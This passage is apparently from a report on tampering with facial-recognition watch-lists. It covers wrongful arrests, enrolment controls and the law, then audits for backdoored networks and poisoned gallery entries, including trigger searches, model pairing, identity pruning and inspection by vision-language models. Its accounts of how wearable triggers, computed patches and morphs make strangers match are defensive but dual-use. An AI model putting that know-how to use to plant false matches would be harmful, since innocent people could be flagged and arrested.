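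The count of 15 is also a minimum, because it includes only people who learned that facial recognition was involved and whose cases became public. The ACLU of Florida's list doesn't name Osorio. Calculating an error rate from the count would require knowing how many arrests followed a facial recognition search.

Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, gave a much higher figure. He said the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in another Detroit case. This was an estimate, and it makes most sense for a search that returns a long list. If a list of 25 people includes the right one, the other 24 names, or 96% of the list, are wrong.

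Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that results from FACES were "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to decide a suspect's identity themselves but didn't specify what evidence they needed, so an officer could think a line-up was enough. The sheriff whose office ran the search said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a match as probable cause. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, likewise blames police for treating possible matches as probable cause.

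These cases support the police view that a match should only be a lead, but they also show that a written policy saying so isn't enough. A more useful rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as phone records or fingerprints. It would protect people from poisoned entries and ordinary errors, even if nobody discovered the tampering.

### What a defendant would need to discover tampering

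To contest a match, a defendant first has to know that police used facial recognition. Randal Quran Reid went to jail in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. None of the warrant applications mentioned the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, and the judge signed them on the word of "a credible source". Police had also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft, and later withdrew them. Reid eventually received a $200,000 settlement.

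Cleveland police also didn't tell the judge about facial recognition when they applied to search Tolbert's home, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The trial judge excluded the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio compares a match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which isn't enough for a warrant on its own.

A defendant may never learn about the search. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how prosecutors may build a case on later evidence, such as a vehicle or a confession, without disclosing the step that first led police to the defendant. The defence then has no reason to ask about the gallery.

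If the defence does learn of the search, it would need more than the score to find out whether someone had tampered with the system:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The original file of the reference picture | An accessory, a patch or signs of editing |
| Who supplied the picture, and any later changes to it | Who had an opportunity to tamper with it |
| The camera frame or still used for the search | Whether it shows the same accessory |
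| All candidates, their scores and the threshold | Whether other people matched almost as well |
| Earlier alerts and search results for the same entry | Whether many different people have matched it |
| The name and version of the software | Which network an expert would need to test |

The history of the watch-list entry may be the most revealing of these records. A single false match looks like an ordinary error, but if the entry has matched ten different people wearing the same glasses, tampering becomes a serious possibility. An unaltered photograph of someone in distinctive glasses could also cause some of these matches.

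An expert could then test the system. If the defendant's match score dropped sharply without the glasses, and strangers matched the watch-list entry when they put the glasses on, the glasses would be the likely cause. The expert should also compare strangers wearing the glasses with other reference pictures that show them. If the strangers matched only the one entry, the fault would probably lie in its reference picture. If they matched every entry that showed the glasses, a backdoor in the network would be more likely, though wearing the same glasses can also affect how an untampered network scores two people.

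These tests require access to the software, because nobody can tell from the numbers in an embedding whether an accessory influenced them. The vendor may object that its network is a trade secret, and the police may object that records of earlier alerts contain other people's names. A court could deal with both objections by letting an independent expert examine the system under a confidentiality order.

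Defendants have had trouble getting even basic records. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine, maintained that the facial recognition system FACES had produced a false match. According to the ACLU of Florida, the software had rated the match as low-confidence, but an analyst told officers that Lynch was the likely seller. He did not get enough information before his trial to challenge the system or the way police had used it.

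## Controls on what enters the gallery

Old alerts and picture files can help a defendant expose tampering, but usually only after an arrest. An operator can prevent the false match by checking each picture before adding it to the gallery. Different checks catch different kinds of tampering. Software that looks for blended faces, for example, is unlikely to flag a genuine photograph of someone in trigger sunglasses.

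### Taking the picture under supervision

An operator has the most control over pictures that its own staff take. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) advise agencies to keep morphs out of their systems, ideally by having a trained attendant photograph each person. The person photographed never handles the file, so they can't blend it with someone else's face, add invisible noise or submit a stranger's photograph.

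Supervision doesn't stop a trigger that the person wears. Chen and colleagues' attack still worked when they photographed the insiders wearing the pattern. A guard could have told the insiders to take it off, but Wu and colleagues doubt that guards would always recognise such a pattern as an attack, because few have a background in information security. Wu and colleagues also plan to explore projecting a pattern onto the face of someone who doesn't know about it. If the camera works in infrared, the attendant wouldn't see the light either.

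The main drawbacks of taking photos under supervision are staff time and travel. Certified photographers at town halls or post offices can shorten the trip. A photo booth needs no attendant if it protects the picture cryptographically and sends it straight to the agency. Ngan and Grother trust booths less because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph. A booth therefore also needs a liveness check.

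Germany has closed off one way to submit altered pictures. In 2018, when applicants could bring their own printed photograph, activists there obtained a passport with a photomontage, a case that Ngan and Grother cite. Since May 2025, Germany has required digital photographs for passports and identity cards, taken either at the government office or by a registered photographer who sends the file through a secure service.

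A dishonest photographer could still alter the file before sending it. Adult passports last up to ten years, so a morphed photo printed before the change could stay in use until 2035. The rule doesn't cover police watch-lists, but any gallery that draws on German passport photographs would benefit from it.

### Removing glasses, hats and masks

The attendant can ask the person to remove anything that covers the face. This takes seconds and defeats any attack in which the enrolled person wears a removable trigger, including FIBA, UniID and backdoors that respond to glasses. The attendant doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

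Asking people to remove accessories doesn't help against a tattoo, a flickering lamp or a morphed photo. Some people also cover their heads for religious or medical reasons. A covering that leaves the whole face visible is less of a concern, because Wenger and colleagues found that triggers worked less well when they weren't on the face.

Rite Aid's policy prohibited glasses in reference pictures, but staff enrolled pictures with glasses anyway. Enrolment software could enforce such a rule by refusing to save a picture while it detects glasses, a hat or a mask. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar measure at doors, where the system would prompt people to remove face masks.

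### Looking for fakes and patches

A liveness check at enrolment can stop someone from presenting a morph on paper or on a screen. It normally needs a live camera, so it is little use for uploaded photographs. It can also accept a real person wearing a trigger, as the door terminals in Chen and colleagues' tests did.

Liveness software can miss even the fakes it is meant to catch. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports that no algorithm in the NIST tests caught every type of attack, though combining several worked better. Each added algorithm may also reject some real people, who then have to try again.

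Patch detectors look for the unusual patterns that attackers compute to mislead a network. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of defence against UniID on a network called MagFace-50, and the attack still worked 79% of the time with one accomplice. They don't give the success rate without the defence for that test, but it was 95% in another test on the same network, so the defence may have stopped only about one attack in six. They note that these methods come from research on classifying images rather than recognising faces.

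An ordinary pair of sunglasses contains no computed pattern for a patch detector to find. Software that reports whether someone is wearing glasses would be more useful here. It would also stop people wearing harmless glasses, but they would only have to take the glasses off.

### Scoring picture quality

An operator can also measure whether a picture is good enough for facial recognition. ISO/IEC 29794-5 is the international standard for measuring this. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), free software that implements the standard. OFIQ gives each picture an overall score and separate scores for properties such as sharpness, lighting and head position. It also scores whether the eyes are visible and whether anything covers the face or head.

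The separate quality scores are more useful against triggers than the overall score. A general quality model let through most of the pictures with triggers in Le Roux and colleagues' test. A low score for visible eyes would flag dark sunglasses even in an otherwise good picture. But clear glasses, a small tattoo or a well-made morph could pass every measure.

Quality checks reduce ordinary errors too. Chen and colleagues recommend them because poor enrolment pictures can raise the false match rate. King argues that, to prevent wrongful arrests, police may need to reject poor probe pictures when investigating minor crimes. A poor reference picture can do more damage than a poor probe because it can flag new people every day until someone removes it.

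The effect of rejecting a photograph depends on whether the operator can take another. At a police station, replacing it takes a minute. If the only picture is a still from a security camera, rejecting it means the person stays off the watch list.

### Detecting blended faces

Morph detectors come in two kinds. Single-picture detectors examine one photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or distortions around the iris. Paired detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine.

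According to NIST, a single-picture detector can catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but only if it was trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. With unfamiliar software, the share caught can fall well below 40%. The best paired detectors are more consistent, catching between 72% and 90% of morphs depending on how they were made. Paired detectors usually use facial recognition to compare identities, so they depend less on the traces left by a particular program.

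The results had not changed much by May 2026. Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop that a leading paired detector would catch about 72% of morphs and wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. She suggested agencies could run such detectors in the background and investigate the flagged pictures afterwards. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the page for its continuing tests, compares detectors at a stricter setting, where they wrongly flag only 3 genuine photographs in 1,000 but generally miss more morphs.

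Buying more accurate facial recognition software doesn't solve the problem. Biometric Update reports that five leading developers greatly reduced their rates of missed matches over seven years, but their software remained about as vulnerable to morphs. A network that can recognise someone after ten years has to tolerate large differences between two pictures, which may also help a morph to match. NIST hopes that software that can tell twins apart would also resist morphs.

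False flags are a bigger problem when more pictures arrive. Suppose a passport agency receives 10,000 photographs and 10 are morphs. A detector that performs as Ngan described would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 100 genuine photographs, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. A police force that adds 50 outside pictures a day to its gallery would get one false flag every two days, which staff could easily investigate.

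Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set a morph detector's threshold according to the risk and the number of cases their staff can review. They suggest that a border gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries that supervise photography. A police force could similarly spend less time checking its own custody photographs than pictures from outside.

When a detector flags a picture, staff can look for visible traces of blending and for scars, moles or ear shapes that differ from those in other photographs. They can also compare the picture with earlier ones of the same person. In the simplified calculation for morphs, a perfect blend of two unrelated people has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each of them. If two genuine pictures of one person typically score 0.85, a new picture of that person should score about

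0.85 × 0.71 ≈ 0.60

against the blend. This is well above what strangers usually score but low for the same person. Ngan and Grother treat such an intermediate score as a possible sign of a morph, but warn that ageing, injury or a poor photograph can also cause one.

Staff can also search the new picture against the existing gallery. A genuine photograph should match earlier pictures of the same person with very high scores, while a morph may match two different people with somewhat lower scores. This check uses software the operator already has, but it can reveal the second person in a morph only if they are in the gallery.

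A worn patch can be harder to detect in this way. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the patch reduced the similarity between the insider's entry and another picture of the insider only from 0.66 to 0.57. It raised the entry's similarity to two accomplices from 0.20 and 0.18 to 0.43 and 0.31, above the network's threshold of 0.24. An official who compared the entry only with the insider's other pictures could easily blame the small drop on lighting or age.

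### Recording where a picture came from

Someone can alter a genuine picture between the camera and the gallery. To make such changes detectable, the camera or enrolment station can add a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key. If the file is changed later, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature doesn't prove that the person wasn't wearing a trigger or that staff entered the right name, and older pictures that were never signed can't be checked this way.

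If a file has no signature, staff can inspect its metadata, which may include the date, location, camera and editing software. Ngan and Grother note that an attacker may accidentally leave the name of a morphing program there. A careful attacker would edit the metadata. Printing and scanning a photograph also removes the original metadata, along with some traces of blending.

Police sometimes use pictures that have passed through several such steps. King reports that the probe in the case of Nijeer Parks, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search, came from a PDF scan of a fake driving licence that someone had dropped at the scene. A picture like that might still be a useful lead, but its file may contain little information about how the original was made. A record of who supplied the picture, and when, would be more informative.

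Requiring a second person to approve each entry makes it harder for one dishonest employee to add a poisoned picture. The approver should check the name, the reason for enrolment and the source, and compare the picture with another of the same person. If each of two people overlooked 20% of poisoned pictures and their mistakes were independent, 4% would get past both. In practice the share would be higher, because a convincing morph is likely to fool both. A second approval also delays urgent entries, for example when a child has just gone missing.

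Access logs record who added, viewed, changed or deleted a picture. They don't block a poisoned picture, but they can deter employees from adding one and help investigators find other entries by the same person. Someone has to read the logs, and they have to be stored where the people they record can't edit them.

*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office wants British police to improve their records so that they clearly show what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it. The office also wants forces to obtain pictures for searches after a crime from "appropriate sources" and keep them no longer than necessary.

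### Removing old entries

An expiry date limits how long a poisoned entry can cause harm. In the station example, if one passer-by in a million wears the accessory and the attack works on 20% of wearers, the entry causes an expected 50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.01 false alerts a day. That adds up to 3.65 over a year, or 0.3 if the entry expires after 30 days and nobody renews it.

Expiry won't help if staff automatically restore the same picture from a police database, so whoever renews an entry should check the picture again. The operator must also delete copies and embeddings, including any that the vendor holds. The drawback of expiry is that a wanted person may drop off the list because nobody renewed the entry in time.

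Staff who suspect tampering should keep the original files. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to reject a suspicious application but keep the photographs and documents as evidence of possible fraud. A watch-list operator can do the same by removing the picture from the live gallery and storing the original file separately.

### When police have only a poor picture

Most of the best controls assume that someone can take another photograph without the accessory, which police can't do with a wanted man they haven't found. If they know his name, they may be able to find a custody, passport or driving licence photograph. If they haven't identified him, a still of him in sunglasses or a hat may be all they have.

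The simplified calculation for FIBA helps to show when such a picture is worth enrolling. If a is the part of the picture's embedding that comes from the glasses, a stranger in the same glasses has a similarity of a² to the entry, and the wanted man without them has at most √(1 − a²):

| Strength of the glasses, a | Wanted man without glasses, at most | Stranger in the same glasses |
|---|---|---|
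| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the picture is useful if the glasses have little influence. If their influence is strong (a = 0.9), the entry matches strangers in the glasses but misses the wanted man whenever he takes them off. The police lose very little by refusing such a picture. But staff can't tell how strong the influence is by looking at the picture, so a rule that refuses every picture with glasses would also exclude some useful ones.

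Enrolling the picture under a stricter threshold has limited value. When a is 0.9, a threshold of 0.85 would stop the false matches in this calculation, but the entry would then find the man only if he wore the same glasses again. When a is 0.7, a threshold of 0.75 would miss him without his glasses and prevent no false matches, because strangers in the glasses already didn't match. A stricter threshold makes more sense for a blurred picture that gets moderately high scores against other blurred faces. Chen and colleagues found that their pattern kept working on most networks up to a threshold of about 0.7, so a small increase may not stop a deliberate attack.

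The remaining option is to enrol the picture and mark it for extra review. Suppose that the ordinary false match rate is one in a million, that a fifth of the station's 50,000 passers-by wear sunglasses, and that sunglasses in both pictures multiply the rate by 30. That is near the top of the range that Le Roux and colleagues measured with identical glasses. The entry would cause

40,000 × 0.000001 + 10,000 × 0.00003 = 0.34

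false alerts a day, or about one every three days. Staff could check these carefully. With 200 such entries, they would face 68 a day and might stop being careful.

The mark on an entry should include a description of what covers the face and a warning not to treat matching glasses as evidence. The procedure for marked entries could also require a second reviewer and have officers ask the person to remove the glasses before deciding whether the match is right. If an entry matches several people wearing the same glasses, staff should suspend it.

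Whether to enroll a poor picture also depends on how serious the case is. King asks for stronger safeguards on the pictures police search with in minor cases, and the same reasoning applies to watch-lists. A shop has little justification for enrolling a poor picture of a suspected shoplifter. For a murder suspect or a missing child, police could reasonably accept a few more false alerts, provided the entry is marked and expires soon.

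Software can also edit the glasses out of a picture, but if the lenses are dark, it has to generate the eyes behind them. The edited image may resemble an innocent person, so it shouldn't enter the gallery as if it were an unedited photograph.

### What the law requires

None of the laws and orders described below explicitly requires an operator to check each reference picture for tampering. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its relevant duties don't apply yet.

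The AI Act already largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, as Muncaster notes. Exceptions include searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. Permitted systems for identifying people at a distance count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Those sections contain the rules on data quality, logging, human oversight and security.

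Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data, and inputs designed to make a model fail. A doctored reference picture isn't training data, but a regulator could argue that it is an input of this kind.

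The Act's other rules also leave gaps at enrolment:

| AI Act rule | What it will require | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data quality | Training and test data that are as free of errors as possible | Reference pictures added after the system is sold |
| Article 12, logging | A record of which reference database each search used | Who added each picture to that database |
| Article 14, human oversight | Two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for police | A second person to approve an enrolment |

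The UK has no specific law on police facial recognition yet. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and secure, and must log changes to data in automated systems. These duties could support a case against a force that ignored obvious tampering, but they don't specify a test for detecting it.

In November 2026 the government called the existing requirements a "vast patchwork" and announced new legislation, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government also promised a legal code of practice for police, a code for businesses and independent tests for bias. The announcement doesn't mention tests for tampering or standards for reference pictures, although the codes could include them. The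 new framework will also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

Many details are still missing. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge and how the rules for businesses would be enforced. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. Immigration officers already have their own rules, which include watch-list safeguards and accuracy thresholds, according to McConvey (2026) in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

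Laws in Illinois, Washington State and Maryland could reduce the harm from a poisoned entry, but none requires staff to look for one. Illinois requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect a person's face data, which makes it very hard for a shop to run a secret watch-list legally. The Illinois law doesn't apply to the police. Washington requires public agencies to test facial recognition under realistic conditions before they use it for important decisions, and to have trained people review the results. Maryland limits police searches to certain crimes and prohibits officers from using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

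The FTC's order against Rite Aid is more specific about shop watch-lists. Besides the five-year ban, it required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid used a similar system again, it would have to tell people when it enrolled them, investigate their complaints and delete their data within five years. It would also have to set standards for picture quality, test the system's accuracy before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks.

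The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025, but other shops can treat it as a guide to what the FTC expects. Telling people they have been enrolled would help expose a picture filed under the wrong name, since the person named could complain. A yearly accuracy test would probably reveal an entry that matches many strangers, like the one from the Bronx, but would be unlikely to reveal one that matches only people in rare glasses, unless the testers happened to wear them.

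## Auditing the gallery and the model for hidden triggers

An accuracy test is more likely to expose a poisoned gallery entry if the auditor adds accessories to the test faces. The auditor can also check the network for a backdoor, and researchers have tested several ways to do this. The gallery audit described here is inferred from how the attacks work, since no published study appears to have tried one on a face watch-list.

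### Counting false matches for each entry

The auditor collects photographs of people known not to be on the watch-list and searches the gallery with each of them. As Tian and colleagues note, any result for a person without an entry must be false. A computer can therefore count the errors for each entry without anyone comparing faces.

The live threshold is too strict for this purpose. London's published figures imply about one false match in 5.5 billion comparisons, so a search with 100,000 faces against 18,000 entries would probably produce no false matches. If the auditor lowers the threshold to accept one stranger in 100,000, each entry will match one face on average. If all entries were equally prone to false matches, the chance that any entry would reach ten matches would be only about 0.2%.

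However, some honest entries are more prone to errors than others. Researchers call people who are easy to impersonate "lambs", and people who succeed at impersonating them "wolves". *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) describes master faces as artificial wolves. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) applies these categories to watch-lists, and counts the 15 people with the highest impostor scores, out of 568, as lambs and wolves. An auditor should therefore expect a few honest entries to have high counts.

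The people classed as lambs can also change with the software's settings, as *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found for iris recognition. The auditor should therefore repeat the count after every software update and compare entries only within the same run.

The software should report every entry above the threshold. If it reports only the best match, a closer lookalike can keep a poisoned entry from being reported. The risk grows with the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, according to research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

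The closest research on entries made to match almost everything is about search engines for text and pictures, which also compare embeddings. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) calls an item unusually close to many others a hub. One picture, altered using 100 random searches, became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test searches. The natural hub that came first most often was the top result for only 102.

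*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for suspicious items by counting how often each one appears across many searches and checking whether those searches have anything in common. A face audit could use the same method, because a legitimate entry should mostly match people who look alike, while a poisoned one may match people of very different ages and appearances. But a picture that matches everybody is much harder to make for face recognition, so a trigger is the more likely problem.

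### Adding accessories to the test faces

For the second part of the audit, software adds 50 common accessories, one at a time, to 1,000 of the faces. The auditor searches the gallery again with each set. In this invented example, entry A is an honest photograph of a man in black sunglasses, and entry B is a poisoned picture of a woman in green glasses:

| Accessory added to 1,000 faces | Matches with a typical entry | Matches with entry A | Matches with entry B |
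|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black sunglasses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green glasses | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Entry B's count jumps to 200 because the trigger works on 20% of wearers, as in the station example. Entry A's single match is unremarkable because identical glasses can multiply false matches by about 30 on a normal network, which would raise its expected count from 0.01 to 0.3. If the auditor investigates only entries with five or more matches, an entry will rarely qualify by chance. Repeating the search at the live threshold then shows whether a suspicious entry could cause false alerts now.

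An auditor with limited time should test more accessories on fewer faces, because the number of accessories matters more. With only 100 faces, entry B would still have about 20 matches.

### Triggers that nobody thought to test

Entry B's count stays at zero if the auditor never adds green glasses, or if the trigger is a computed pattern or a combination such as a hat and a bow tie. Testing every pair of 50 accessories takes 1,225 runs. In search engines, methods for reducing natural hubs similarly didn't work against hubs that targeted searches about one chosen concept.

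In an all-to-one attack, however, the gallery entry has to show the trigger. The auditor could therefore test for it without guessing what it is, by copying the accessory from each reference picture that has one and pasting it onto 100 other faces. If these strangers match the entry, something is wrong with the picture or the network. This should also work for FIBA's pattern. The auditor must copy only the accessory, because pasting the listed person's eyes and nose onto strangers could make them match even without a trigger.

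This method needs the original pictures, so it fails if the operator has kept only the embeddings. It would also miss most morphs and UniID entries, which match a few chosen people who wear nothing unusual. Nobody appears to have tested it, and Le Roux and colleagues leave detecting poisoned embeddings to future research.

### Searching a network for its trigger

An auditor who has the network can search for triggers more efficiently. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) first compute a rough pattern that activates the backdoor, then look for a real accessory that resembles it. Besides the network, the auditor needs about 200 clean face pictures and a collection of accessory images, but no poisoned pictures.

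For a suspected target person t, the computer looks for a pattern v that gives the lowest average value of

L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁

over the clean pictures x. The first term is low when the network f identifies the altered faces as t. TV(v) penalises patterns with many edges, and ‖v‖₁ penalises patterns that change much of the picture. The fixed numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. The computer then finds the position and size at which each accessory best fits the pattern, adds it to test faces and ranks the accessories by how often the network names t.

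Raj and colleagues trained 50 networks with one accessory as the trigger and 10 with two. The accessories were sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. The search collection contained similar objects but no exact copies. The table shows how often an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five:

| Trigger and search collection | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
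| One accessory, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories together | 20% | 0% |

The brute-force search tried every object at several positions and sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, while the guided search's accuracy fell only slightly.

A gallery audit can reveal a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. If the trigger is a pair of green glasses, a similar pair from another manufacturer may be enough. In 92% of the single-accessory cases, the guided search found an object that fooled the network more than 80% of the time. A brute-force search did so in 82% of cases.

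The method was much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor. In a test with 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks, Raj and colleagues report that it detected 94% of the poisoned ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. The 94% can't be a count of ten networks, so it may be an average over several runs. If one network in 100 on the market had a backdoor, only about 2% of flagged networks would have one. The researchers think the false alarms come from accidental weaknesses, which is plausible because glasses can make strangers match on a clean network too.

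All these networks could output only names from a fixed list, so the search could test each name as a target. A watch-list's feature extractor has no such list, but an auditor could add the same accessory to photos of many different people and measure how often they match each other. This test doesn't require a suspected target or a poisoned gallery entry. If the accessory triggers a strong backdoor, the match rate should be close to 100%, far above the rate for similar accessories, though this is an inference from how all-to-one attacks work.

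Searching a feature extractor for an arbitrary pattern would be less informative. FIBA shows that computed patterns can make people look alike to clean networks too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the training.

### Comparing the embeddings of two networks

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which is to run two networks side by side and check whether their outputs agree for each picture. The defender needs both networks' embeddings and some ordinary face pictures, but no names, training data or access to the networks' inner workings.

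Two networks arrange faces differently, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore train a translator, which converts an embedding e from one network into the other's arrangement:

e′ = W e + c

The table of numbers W and the list c are the same for every picture. The computer calculates the cosine similarity between e′ and the second network's embedding. The similarity should be high for an ordinary face and low if a trigger makes one network treat Anna as Tom while the other still recognises Anna.

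The team tested this with two networks, FaceNet and InsightFace, and two digital triggers, a large checkerboard and a small square. Each backdoor made one chosen impostor match one chosen victim. The results depended heavily on how many ordinary pictures the defender was willing to flag. The table gives the average and range over ten combinations of networks and triggers:

| Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged | Triggered pictures missed, average | Range |
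|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 14–91% |
| 1% | 22% | 1–49% |
| 5% | 4% | 0–13% |

Applying a test that flags 5% of pictures to all 50,000 passers-by at the station would produce 2,500 flags a day. An operator could instead apply it only to pictures that have already caused an alert. London's log has 2,435 alerts for January to early September 2026, so this would add about 120 reviews over that period, or one every two days.

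People wearing accessories would account for a disproportionate share of these reviews. At the 5% setting, even pairs of networks without backdoors flagged between 13% and 31% of pictures that showed one of the triggers.

Model pairing requires two networks that don't share the same backdoor. Neither has to be known to be clean, contrary to what Le Roux and colleagues write. The original experiments included pairs in which each network had a different backdoor. At the 1% setting, those pairs missed 31% of pictures with the large trigger and 12% with the small one. Unnervik and colleagues argue that planting an identical backdoor in products from two suppliers would be particularly hard.

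Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work against all-to-one attacks but did not test this. If they are right, the operator could also run it on the gallery, because the poisoned reference picture shows the trigger. At the 1% setting, staff would have to examine about 180 honest pictures in a gallery of 18,000.

Unnervik's doctoral thesis describes a different check, which compares the internal numbers of a suspect network with those of clean ones. The check requires a set of clean networks, which a developer is more likely to have than a police force.

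### Removing the poisoned identity during training

A developer can try to stop the network from learning the backdoor. A network trained from scratch usually learns the trigger faster than it learns real faces, so Le Roux and colleagues' defence, early identity pruning, removes the people whose pictures the network learns to identify most quickly. The developer needs control of the training but doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the data.

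The software records how often the network correctly identifies each person in the training data. Starting at batch 500, it removes the best-recognised person every 500 batches until it has removed ten people. The printed algorithm selects the person with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, but the description makes clear that this is a mistake.

The researchers tried the defence on five feature extractors. The attack's success rate was zero after batch 3,000, by which time the software would have removed six people. The finished networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones. At least nine of the ten people removed were innocent, but this is a small loss in a data set of thousands of people.

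The defence depends on the poisoned pictures sharing one name. If the attacker shuffled the names, as in the attempts to match every entry, no single name would be unusually easy to learn, and pruning might remove only innocent people. Le Roux and colleagues don't report testing this.

Pruning may also fail when an attacker adds a backdoor to a finished network. The network already recognises many people well, so the poisoned identity may not stand out early in the additional training. A customer who buys a finished network can't use this defence and has to ask the developer for evidence that they used it.

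### Asking vision-language models to inspect pictures

The defences described so far examine how a face recognition network behaves. Another approach is to look for the trigger itself with a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial models to look for suspicious patches, make-up, accessories and signs of digital editing. Their system flagged a picture if at least three of the models found something.

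The defender needs the pictures and access to the five models, but not the face recognition network. The researchers tested 100 pictures from each of two face collections, PubFig and LFW:

| Model | Poisoned pictures flagged, PubFig | Clean pictures wrongly flagged, PubFig | Clean pictures wrongly flagged, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 17 of 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 | 22 of 83 |
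| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 10 | 43 of 90 | 6 of 83 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 10 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 83 |
| Majority vote | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 83 |

Every model also flagged all 17 poisoned LFW pictures. The majority vote was right for 95% of the PubFig pictures and 99% of the LFW pictures. GPT-4.1 was right every time, so the vote did worse than GPT-4.1 alone. But the defender couldn't have known in advance which model would be best. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

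Because the sample of poisoned faces was small, catching all 27 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 90%. At the error rates for clean pictures, a check of 18,000 reference pictures would wrongly flag between about 220 and 1,000. Reviewing those would be a lot of work, but an operator would need to do it only once for each picture.

Real sunglasses are harder to detect because the researchers asked about accessories that looked digitally inserted or inconsistent, and a real pair in an unedited photograph is neither. For a gallery audit, it would be better to have the model list everything on or near each face, then compare the lists across entries, though this is untested. Sending custody photographs to a commercial service also creates a privacy problem, which the operator could avoid by running a model on its own computers.

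Wahida and colleagues also remove triggers by making small changes to flagged pictures until a classifier names the right person. They report success with every poisoned picture. But the method uses the person's true name and a classifier trained only on clean pictures, and a watch-list operator may have neither. If the name on an entry were wrong, the method would alter the picture to match the wrong person. An operator should replace a suspicious reference picture rather than repair it this way.

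### When the network is clean

Checks for a planted backdoor cannot show that a gallery is safe. The FIBA attack needs only a doctored reference picture, so the network has no hidden behaviour to find and its training data contains nothing to remove. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that traditional backdoor defences don't apply to their attack. Replacing the network may not help either, because the pattern also works on other networks.

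Model pairing might still detect the pattern, because it tests individual pictures. A pattern could shift a face's embedding in unrelated directions on two clean networks, so the embeddings would not match after translation. Nobody appears to have tried this with FIBA.

Chen and colleagues tried to make a clean network more resistant through adversarial training, in which a network practises on inputs designed to fool it. For each batch of face pictures, a computer looked for a small change z that made all the faces as similar as possible when added to every picture. The researchers then adjusted the network to reduce

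L_names(x + z) + S(x + z)

where x stands for the pictures in the batch. L_names is high when the network fails to identify the altered faces, and S is high when altered pictures of different people have similar embeddings.

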